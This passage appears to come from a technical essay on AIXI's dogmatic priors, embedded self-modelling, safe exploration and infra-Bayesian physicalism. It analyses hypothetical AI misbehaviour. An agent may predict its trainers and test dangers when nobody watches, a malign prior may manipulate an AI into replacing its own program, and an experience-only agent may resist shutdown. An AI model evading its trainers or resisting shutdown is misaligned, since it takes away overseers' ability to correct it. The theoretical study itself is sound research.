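Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far this can go. They pick any computable policy π and build an environment ν that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

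They call the result a dogmatic prior. If ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99 percent of the weight for as long as the agent follows π, whatever it observes, because ν and ξ give its percepts the same probability. Deviating is therefore worth less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if everything goes perfectly in the remaining 1 percent of cases. AIXI follows π, even if π is a program that does nothing, as long as π's expected value under ξ is more than 0.01.

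The new prior still includes every environment that the old one did, with at least 1/200 of its former weight. This change has little effect on a pure predictor, whose bound on total squared error rises by ln 200, or about 5.3, but it can determine every action of an agent that acts. Leike later extended the theorem to classes that do not contain the mixture ξ, by adding a copy of each environment that differs only in punishing deviation.

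AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but this now means much less. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on this measure, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum if the weights are chosen to suit it. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for any two different policies, some computable environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second once their actions differ. They conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

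Perhaps nobody would choose such a prior. Commenters on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong post about the result, suspected that an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem, but they had no proof. Leike and Hutter call their own reference machines unnatural and note that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also describe agents that avoid the problem. For example, an agent that cares only about the next reward still learns to predict sequences, because a threat about the distant future doesn't affect its choice.

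### Opening the service panel

A much milder prior is enough to stop an agent from examining itself. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.5 per cycle as it is. A loose memory board holds it back, and if it could open its panel safely, it would find the fault and earn 0.9 per cycle from then on. But opening the panel might short-circuit the processor and leave it with 0 forever. If the robot gives harm a probability *q*, it looks only if

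$$0.9\,(1-q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, if } q < \tfrac{4}{9}$$

At *q* = 1/2, looking is worth 0.45 and the robot leaves the panel shut. If the panel is in fact harmless, the robot loses 0.4 every cycle. The error bound holds, and the robot's predictions are accurate throughout because it predicts only the results of leaving the panel shut.

A single bit of description length can determine whether the robot opens the panel. If the two hypotheses differ only about the panel, and "opening it is fatal" is one bit shorter than "opening it is safe", then *q* is 2/3 and the robot never opens it. If it is one bit longer, *q* is 1/3 and the robot opens the panel at once. Changing the reference machine can easily shift the lengths by that much. The robot that opens the panel may fare worse than the one that doesn't, because if opening it really is fatal, the robot won't survive to use the evidence.

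The robot with *q* = 1/2 could still correct this belief. If the memory fault gets worse and ordinary work brings in less than 0.45, the robot will open the panel, but it will leave a milder fault uninvestigated indefinitely. It could also see technicians open other robots safely, although this helps only if its hypotheses treat its own panel like theirs.

### Teaching by reward

People who know the dangers could try to use rewards to teach the agent the caution it lacks. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger's fictional defender of AIXI, Xia, builds on Hutter's suggestion that a human watch the agent and press a button when it does the right thing. Xia suggests that a second button could lower the reward a little as AIXI lifts the anvil or approaches the rim of a volcano.

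Bensinger answers that some dangers give no warning. Punishing a robot near the edge will keep it away from cliffs, but a mountain rescue robot has to work on cliffs, where one wrong movement is fatal. He also argues that AIXI would learn to predict its trainers instead of the danger, so it would ignore any threat it expected them to overlook. If it noticed that a trainer's hand always moves towards the button before a punishment, it would have reason to test what happens at the cliff when nobody is there.

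Bensinger's remaining objection is that training punishments are small and soon over. Suppose the robot has 1,000 cycles left at a reward of 0.5 each, or 500 in all, and has learned that going over the edge of the loading dock reduces its total by 5. It considers the possibility that a better charger at the bottom would raise its reward to 0.9 per cycle, a gain of 400. If it expects to lose 5 from a failed jump, it will jump if it gives the charger a probability above 1.2 percent. If it knew that it would lose all 500, it would jump only above 56 percent. Bensinger therefore thinks that the punishment might have to be about as large as AIXI's maximum future reward, and that fear of it might then dominate AIXI's behavior.

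Xia also suggests putting AIXI through a simulated hell when it is first created, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. In effect, this would deliberately give AIXI a dogmatic prior. Bensinger argues that if the hell is frightening enough to stop AIXI from ever testing the belief, the fear may spread to harmless actions, but if AIXI does test it, the deception fails.

Others found these objections too strong. One commenter argued that a robot that has lost more reward with every step towards a fire should expect to lose still more inside it, since a hypothesis with treasure in the flames takes extra bits to specify. The commenter added that children, too, learn what their parents think is deadly. One of the anonymous AIXI researchers also compared the training to bringing up a child, and thought it might even be easier because AIXI, unlike a teenager, explores no more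 than is rational. The researcher thought trainers might keep control until AIXI settled on a view of the world that fits everything it sees but would predict wrongly if it acted differently.

That last defence depends on the agent's false beliefs about untried actions staying uncorrected, so it may produce a careful robot but not one that understands its own hardware. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* makes the same distinction between behaviour and belief. AIXI cannot decide to limit its own computation, but it could learn to press a button that cuts its calculation short if pressing it brought more reward. According to the post, though, such training may need a human of "unfeasibly large intelligence" to give the rewards.

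### Ignorance of traps and failure to model oneself

Xia complains more generally that humans also predict badly what an untried change will do to them. Bensinger agrees, and says he could not predict in detail what a new hallucinogen would do to him. But he can watch other people take it and draw conclusions about himself, because he believes his brain is like theirs. He denies that AIXI can make this kind of inference.

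The dispute mixes two problems. One is that the agent doesn't know which actions are traps, meaning actions that cause permanent loss, and no learner can avoid this problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a short proof. In one environment, action *a* earns 1 per step and action *b* leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. The same limit applies to a person, or to a robot with a perfect diagram of its own circuits.

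The other problem is failing to apply a known fact to oneself. We can distinguish this from ignorance by supplying the missing fact and checking whether the agent chooses better. If AIXI learns which action leads to the permanent 0, it takes the other one, so its mistake was ignorance. The embedded best response at the puddle, however, would drive through the water even if it were almost certain that this would ruin its chip.

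Some designs have both problems. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considered an AIXItl whose outputs can rewrite its own source code. It would probably replace itself with a useless program before it learned not to, which the commenter regarded as a problem for any agent that starts without detailed information. AIXItl also assumes that its outputs do not change its code. Telling it which edits are dangerous would help only if it could use that information to choose its next edit.

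### Snarks and a machine with a childhood

A biased prior can do more damage when the agent is part of the world, because its code may then matter as well as its actions. Kosoy noticed this problem in her two-universe formula for scoring programs. She imagined a prior that gives a very high probability to a universe inhabited by Snarks. When a Snark sees a robot whose machine code is "000000...", it produces a huge amount of utility. If the robot has any other code, the Snark eats it and produces a huge amount of negative utility.

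Suppose one universe has 99 percent of the weight. A program of all zeros earns a reward of 1 in that universe and 0 in every other, and a program that can learn earns the reverse. The expected reward is then 0.99 for the zeros and 0.01 for the learning program. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps updating and will abandon its policy once the rewards get bad enough, but a robot whose program is all zeros can no longer update.

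Kosoy's remedy was to divide the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. The child receives the same inputs as the adult and can read the adult's internal state, or at least its outputs. The child has no outputs of its own and can only write a program into a "template memory". When the human operator chooses, the system copies this program into the adult machine, which then acts on the world.

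The formula now scores programs for the child under the assumption only that the template holds what the child's program would have written, not that this program runs on the child machine. A Snark that reacts to the child's code therefore cannot affect the score. The child can spend its time observing, and if it finds good evidence that there are no Snarks, it can write an adult program that can think.

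This design lets the agent learn even if its prior would have punished learning, but it rests on several assumptions. The child treats itself as Cartesian, so it cannot consider the side effects of its own computation or the possibility that its machine fails to follow its rules. If it can read the adult's memory, it may discover a faulty cell there, but not in its own memory. The child also cannot run experiments, so Kosoy suggests that the adult machine meanwhile run a demonstration program that tries out the machine's outputs. The program has to be varied enough to be informative without leading the robot into a trap, so its writer needs some knowledge of where the traps are. Kosoy had no proof that the choice of reference machine would matter only weakly under this design, and she named this as the theorem to look for.

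A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* made a similar proposal. During a "pure learning" phase, an operator would override the agent's controls and force it to try various outputs until it stopped believing in the hell. In the warehouse, a technician could open the robot's panel. Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to stop. The prior might favour a universe exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no acceptable training would refute that. The commenter concluded that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior and may not correct a bad one. The proposer replied that an agent with limited computing power effectively starts from a distorted version of even a good prior, so it still needs the learning phase.

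### Exploration with guarantees

Some agents explore enough on their own to learn what AIXI may never test. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges to the best value available from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues review three such designs. The Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With *q* = 1/2, the agent would soon draw an environment in which the panel is safe, and open the panel. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, and it meets the strong definition if its planning horizon is bounded. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal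 Agent in General Environments* (2019) leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can meet it.

Simpler methods don't suffice. For example, an agent that explores at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t* can miss features of the world that appear less and less often.

The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so it doesn't ensure that the agent avoids traps. A robot that has destroyed its processor counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

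Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. Suppose such an agent is a robot that opens its panel ten times and then never again, although it always could. Some computable environment matches the real one so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh opening. To be optimal there too, the robot has to open the panel again. The same reasoning applies after any number of openings, so the robot never stops for good. If each opening carries a 1 percent risk of destroying it, its chance of surviving 300 openings is about 5 percent, and in the long run the chance falls to zero. The proof assumes that the real environment does not itself offer near-maximum reward forever. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

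One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. They think it is reasonable that AIXI may also stop exploring at some point.

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its horizon is bounded, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They grant that a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions would be better than Mentee if the mentor could reliably recognize those actions as they arise, but they doubt that a mentor could do this in many complex environments. A technician might never type a certain destructive sequence of commands into the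 robot because it is long and strange, yet fail to recognize the danger if the robot proposed it. When Mentee is not exploring, however, it maximizes reward according to its own beliefs, so it could still open the panel if it falsely believed that doing so was safe.

Kosoy proves a comparable result for an agent that can delegate single actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times as long raises the bound on lost reward about 1,000-fold and the typical number of delegations only about tenfold. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, so it doesn't apply to the Solomonoff prior. Mentee's guarantee covers all computable environments, but it is relative to the mentor's performance. If the technician never opens the panel, a robot can do as well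 as the technician while still believing that the panel is deadly.

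## How much evidence it takes to find oneself in the physics

A robot that runs the right tests must also run enough of them. The error bound limits its total squared error to *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the true hypothesis. The amount of evidence it needs therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe a world with the robot in it.

### What the bits pay for

Such a hypothesis needs the laws of physics, the initial conditions and a bridge rule. If a program states these one after another, then

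$$K \le K_{\text{laws}} + K_{\text{initial}} + K_{\text{bridge}} + c$$

where *c* is the small cost of joining them. Nobody knows the real lengths, but invented ones show how each part adds to the bound:

| Part of the hypothesis | Length in bits | Contribution to the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 | 693 |
| Initial conditions | 3,000 | 2,079 |
| Bridge rule | 6,000 | 4,159 |
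| Total | 10,000 | 6,931 |

The bridge rule alone leaves room for about 208,000 binary predictions that are off by 0.1.

A hypothesis can leave some initial conditions random instead of specifying them. Suppose a shelf may hold any number of boxes from 0 to 127. Specifying the number makes the hypothesis 7 bits longer. Leaving it random avoids the extra length, but then the hypothesis gives the correct count a probability of only 1/128. This reduces the hypothesis's weight by the same factor as 7 extra bits would, but only if the robot looks at the shelf.

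A bridge rule has to locate the robot and then translate its physical state into percepts. Locating it takes fairly few bits, roughly 300 to pick out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe and 70 more to pick out one millisecond of its history. The translation may take far more, because it has to define "the camera shows green" in the terms of the basic laws, which may describe nothing but fields.

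How long the robot needs to recover these bits depends on how much better the true hypothesis predicts its percepts than a rival does. Suppose a rival is 6,000 bits shorter because it only lists regularities in the camera pictures. If the true hypothesis predicts each picture better by 100 bits, it makes up the difference after 60 pictures. Now suppose a rival, also 6,000 bits shorter, is wrong only about the rate of memory faults, which it puts at one in 1,000 when the true rate is one in 100. Each checked read then favours the true hypothesis by only about 0.02 bits on average, so the robot needs about 296,000 reads. At one read a minute, day and night, that takes almost seven months.

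### The reference machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. If a machine *V* can run the programs of another machine *U* once it has read an interpreter of *c* bits, then for every hypothesis ν

$$K_V(\nu) \le K_U(\nu) + c$$

Moving from *U* to *V* thus adds at most *c* ln 2 to the error bound, or about 555,000 for an interpreter of 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits). This amount doesn't grow with the robot's lifetime, so the average extra error per prediction due to the choice of machine falls towards zero.

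The choice of universal machine can determine whether the robot corrects a false belief within a finite lifetime. Correction is delayed when the machine lengthens the true hypothesis but not its rivals. Adding 800,000 bits to every hypothesis would leave their odds unchanged. Suppose *V* treats a first digit of 1 as a complete program for the hypothesis with the wrong fault rate, and runs ordinary programs only after reading 800,000 zeros. *V* is still universal, but the robot now needs about 40 million checked reads to correct its belief, which would take about 75 years at one a minute. For any finite lifetime, a long enough row of zeros would delay the correction past its end. And if two hypotheses give the same probability to all percepts, the initial odds between them, which the machine sets, never change.

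A designer can also use this freedom to help the robot. An instruction that returns the readings of a simulated copy of the robot's camera chip would cut the bridge rule from 6,000 bits to a handful. Such an instruction amounts to an innate model built into the reference machine. If a technician later fits a different camera, the instruction will describe the wrong chip, and the robot will need as much evidence to learn the new bridge rule as it would have needed without the instruction.

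### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to treating an intelligent program as separate from the machine that runs it, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett calls this separation "computational dualism", after Descartes. If *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the interpreter and *f*₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals, success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). A claim about how well *f*₁ performs by itself is therefore subjective.

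Bennett accepts that changing the reference machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. His objection concerns agents that act, and it relies on Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI scores highest only if the scorer uses AIXI's own reference machine. This result undermines the claim that AIXI is objectively the best agent, but it doesn't affect the error bound for prediction. Bennett even concludes that a change of machine doesn't affect which model is considered most plausible. This is too strong, because the machine with 800,000 zeros reverses the ranking for 75 years.

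The objection does apply to prediction, but for a different reason. A reference machine is only used to measure programs, whereas Bennett's interpreter is also the physical chip. If the robot's chip skips the updates for failed reads, no constant limits the resulting error. A theorem about the software therefore applies to the robot only with a further assumption about its hardware.

Bennett's alternative starts from the hardware, with an "abstraction layer", a finite vocabulary of statements that the states of a particular machine can make true or false. The learner looks for the weakest policy that fits its examples, meaning the one that permits the most completions, instead of the simplest. In Bennett's experiments, weak policies generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. The proof that this choice is optimal assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and the number of completions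 depends on the vocabulary chosen. A robot built this way would still start with a description of its own chip that might be wrong.

### Robots and clumps of dust

In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel argued that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Kosoy explained why to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Physicists use Occam's razor to look for simple theories of fields or particles, but such a theory doesn't specify what an eye will see when its owner turns their head. A Cartesian agent's hypothesis must also include the bridge rule, which translates the theory into observations, so the true hypothesis is complicated even in a universe with simple laws.

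Kosoy and Appel also observe that a bridge rule for a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits to specify as one for a robot. A Cartesian agent with a simplicity prior therefore starts out considering itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

A few thousand bits is not much evidence to require, since the robot's camera supplies that many within minutes and hypotheses that locate the robot in dust predict the shelves poorly. Kosoy and Appel accept this for Solomonoff induction but doubt that it holds for practical learners, for which the difficulty of learning may grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis. They give the example of an agent that must guess a password. Suppose the robot's diagnostic mode opens with a 20-bit code. The code adds only about 14 to the error bound, because the robot soon learns to predict that each guess will fail, but finding it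 takes about 524,000 guesses on average.

They also object that a Cartesian agent gives too much weight to exceptions in the laws of physics. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. If the robot is a Cartesian agent, it may consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A program that already computes the pixels needs perhaps 20 more bits to include this exception, so the hypothesis starts at about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would find it far less plausible than that, since the laws of nature don't depend on what one camera records. The exception matters most when the robot's senses fail, which is also when the robot most needs to predict what is happening to its hardware.

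Because a shorter bridge rule makes a hypothesis more likely, the prior can also favour strange hypotheses about the robot's whole situation. Kosoy described one such scenario to Filan, which came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws simulate everything an AI sees and write the result somewhere easy to describe, such as a row of particle spins. Their bridge rule might be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which makes the simulation about 10³⁰ times as likely. They can then make the simulation differ from reality at a moment they choose, for instance by predicting a catastrophe unless the AI replaces its own program. The AI's observations would soon refute the simulation, but the bound on total error easily allows one bad prediction, so it doesn't stop the AI from replacing itself first.

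### Looking for one's own program

Kosoy and Appel's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which drops the bridge rule. The agent starts from a description of the universe that gives no special place to its senses and searches that universe for its own program.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with a world too large for the agent to describe completely. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. Kosoy calls the uncertainty about which distribution is right Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose the robot understands its memory but not the flickering light in the warehouse. The light could mislead an ordinary Bayesian about the fault rate, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the fault rate and allow the light to behave in any way.

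Each hypothesis in the new framework is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. Beliefs about the two are connected. For example, a person running a program on a computer may not know what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that they will match.

The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that uses such connections to work out which programs a universe runs. The test is whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose that, according to some hypothesis, a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The overlap between the two cases is

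$$\min(0.9,\,0.2) + \min(0.1,\,0.8) = 0.3$$

The probability that the universe runs the program is then at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the overlap would be 1 and the lamp would be no evidence that the program runs. If it always lit up for 1 and never for 0, the program would certainly be running.

Now let the program be the robot's own, which takes a history of percepts and actions and returns the next action. Suppose the history ends with a count of 12 boxes, and the program may output "left" or "right". If the universe would look different depending on the output, then the universe runs the robot's program on that history, which means the robot exists there and has counted 12 boxes. If no history passes this test, the robot doesn't exist in that universe and can largely ignore the hypothesis.

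This definition handles some kinds of damage without a special rule. When the baler crushes the planning circuit, nothing in the world depends on the program's next output, so the program has stopped running. When a puddle ruins only the chip that sends commands, the voltages in the planning circuit still depend on the output, so the program is running even though the robot doesn't move.

The exception for black pixels now takes more bits to state, because a hypothesis has to describe the camera in physical terms. The simulators also lose their initial advantage, since the true hypothesis no longer needs a bridge rule. In the invented example, dropping that rule would shorten the true hypothesis from 10,000 bits to 4,000. But the framework has no counterpart of Solomonoff's error bound that would give a performance guarantee based on the shorter length. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel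 had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses. She expected a simple one to hold if an easy, harmless experiment could reveal which universe the agent is in.

The agent also needs to know its own program, which is easy to arrange because a program can be written with access to its own text. But a Cartesian agent imitating a physicalist one would have to include that text in its hypothesis. If the robot's program is 50,000 bits long, this adds far more to the hypothesis than a 6,000-bit bridge rule does. No finite program computes AIXI, so its hypothesis would have to be infinitely long. Kosoy thinks that some Cartesian agents might still discover physicalism if they had a computer that could run a short version of their own code.

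Knowing its own program doesn't guarantee that an agent's memories are true. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, the agent treats an action as its own choice only if the universe also ran its program at every earlier point in the remembered history and the remembered actions are those the program would have chosen. Without this condition, Kosoy explained, the agent would have to allow for simulations that start it with invented memories, and could never learn anything with certainty. The condition excludes false memories rather than correcting them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) acknowledges that formal guarantees would require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. The warehouse robot, whose memory fails in the heat, violates that assumption.

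### Preferences about programs

The most controversial feature of the original framework is that a physicalist agent can only have preferences about which programs run and what they output. As Filan pointed out, such an agent can't distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one. If the robot valued full shelves, it would value a detailed simulation of full shelves as much as real ones. Kosoy accepts this and suggests that some may find it liberating.

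She was less comfortable with the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. The principle follows from how the bridge transform treats ignorance. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs running, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. Because the agent plans for the worst case, in which the program always runs, a preference that it not run has no effect.

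An agent that cares only about its own experiences must regard death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. No agent of this kind can think it better for a suffering mind not to exist. Kosoy and Appel considered several replies to these odd consequences but settled on none. Humans may not be physicalists in the required sense, or the formalism may contain a mistake. An agent that seems to prefer death to a terrible life may give some probability to an afterlife. The last option was to accept the consequences.

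The 2025 post removes the principle by using a "conservative" bridge transform, which treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be. In the post's example, the universe has computed 7 × 9 if someone has entered it into a working calculator, or has merely arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If nothing physical depends on the answer, the agent can now conclude that the computation does not run, and can prefer that it not run.

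After this change, more information can introduce a possibility that the agent had excluded, when it ought to eliminate possibilities. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs and only one possible state of the physical world. If the hypothesis leaves the output open, the conservative transform implies that the program is definitely not running. If the agent then narrows the hypothesis to one output, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy believes that part of the old principle still holds, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

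### What the agent could learn

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses the monotonicity problem and identifies the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap in the framework. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to quantum theory, but calls it "still somewhat tentative". In the version Kosoy outlined to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how these values are correlated.

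Kosoy, who now calls the framework formal computational realism, has also proposed a definition of learning for it. She observes that an agent can't in general learn which physical universe it inhabits, because some experiments are traps, but it can learn mathematics if it has enough computing power and can ignore the side effects of its calculations. Her agent therefore has a simulator that runs computations, a learner that studies the results, and a controller that acts on the program the learner writes. As the learner's mathematics improves, the agent's plans approach the best ones under its prior about physics.

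An agent of this kind could work out what heat does to a memory cell of a given design. But the definition does not require the agent to discover which design its own memory cells have, and it assumes that the simulator reports its results correctly.
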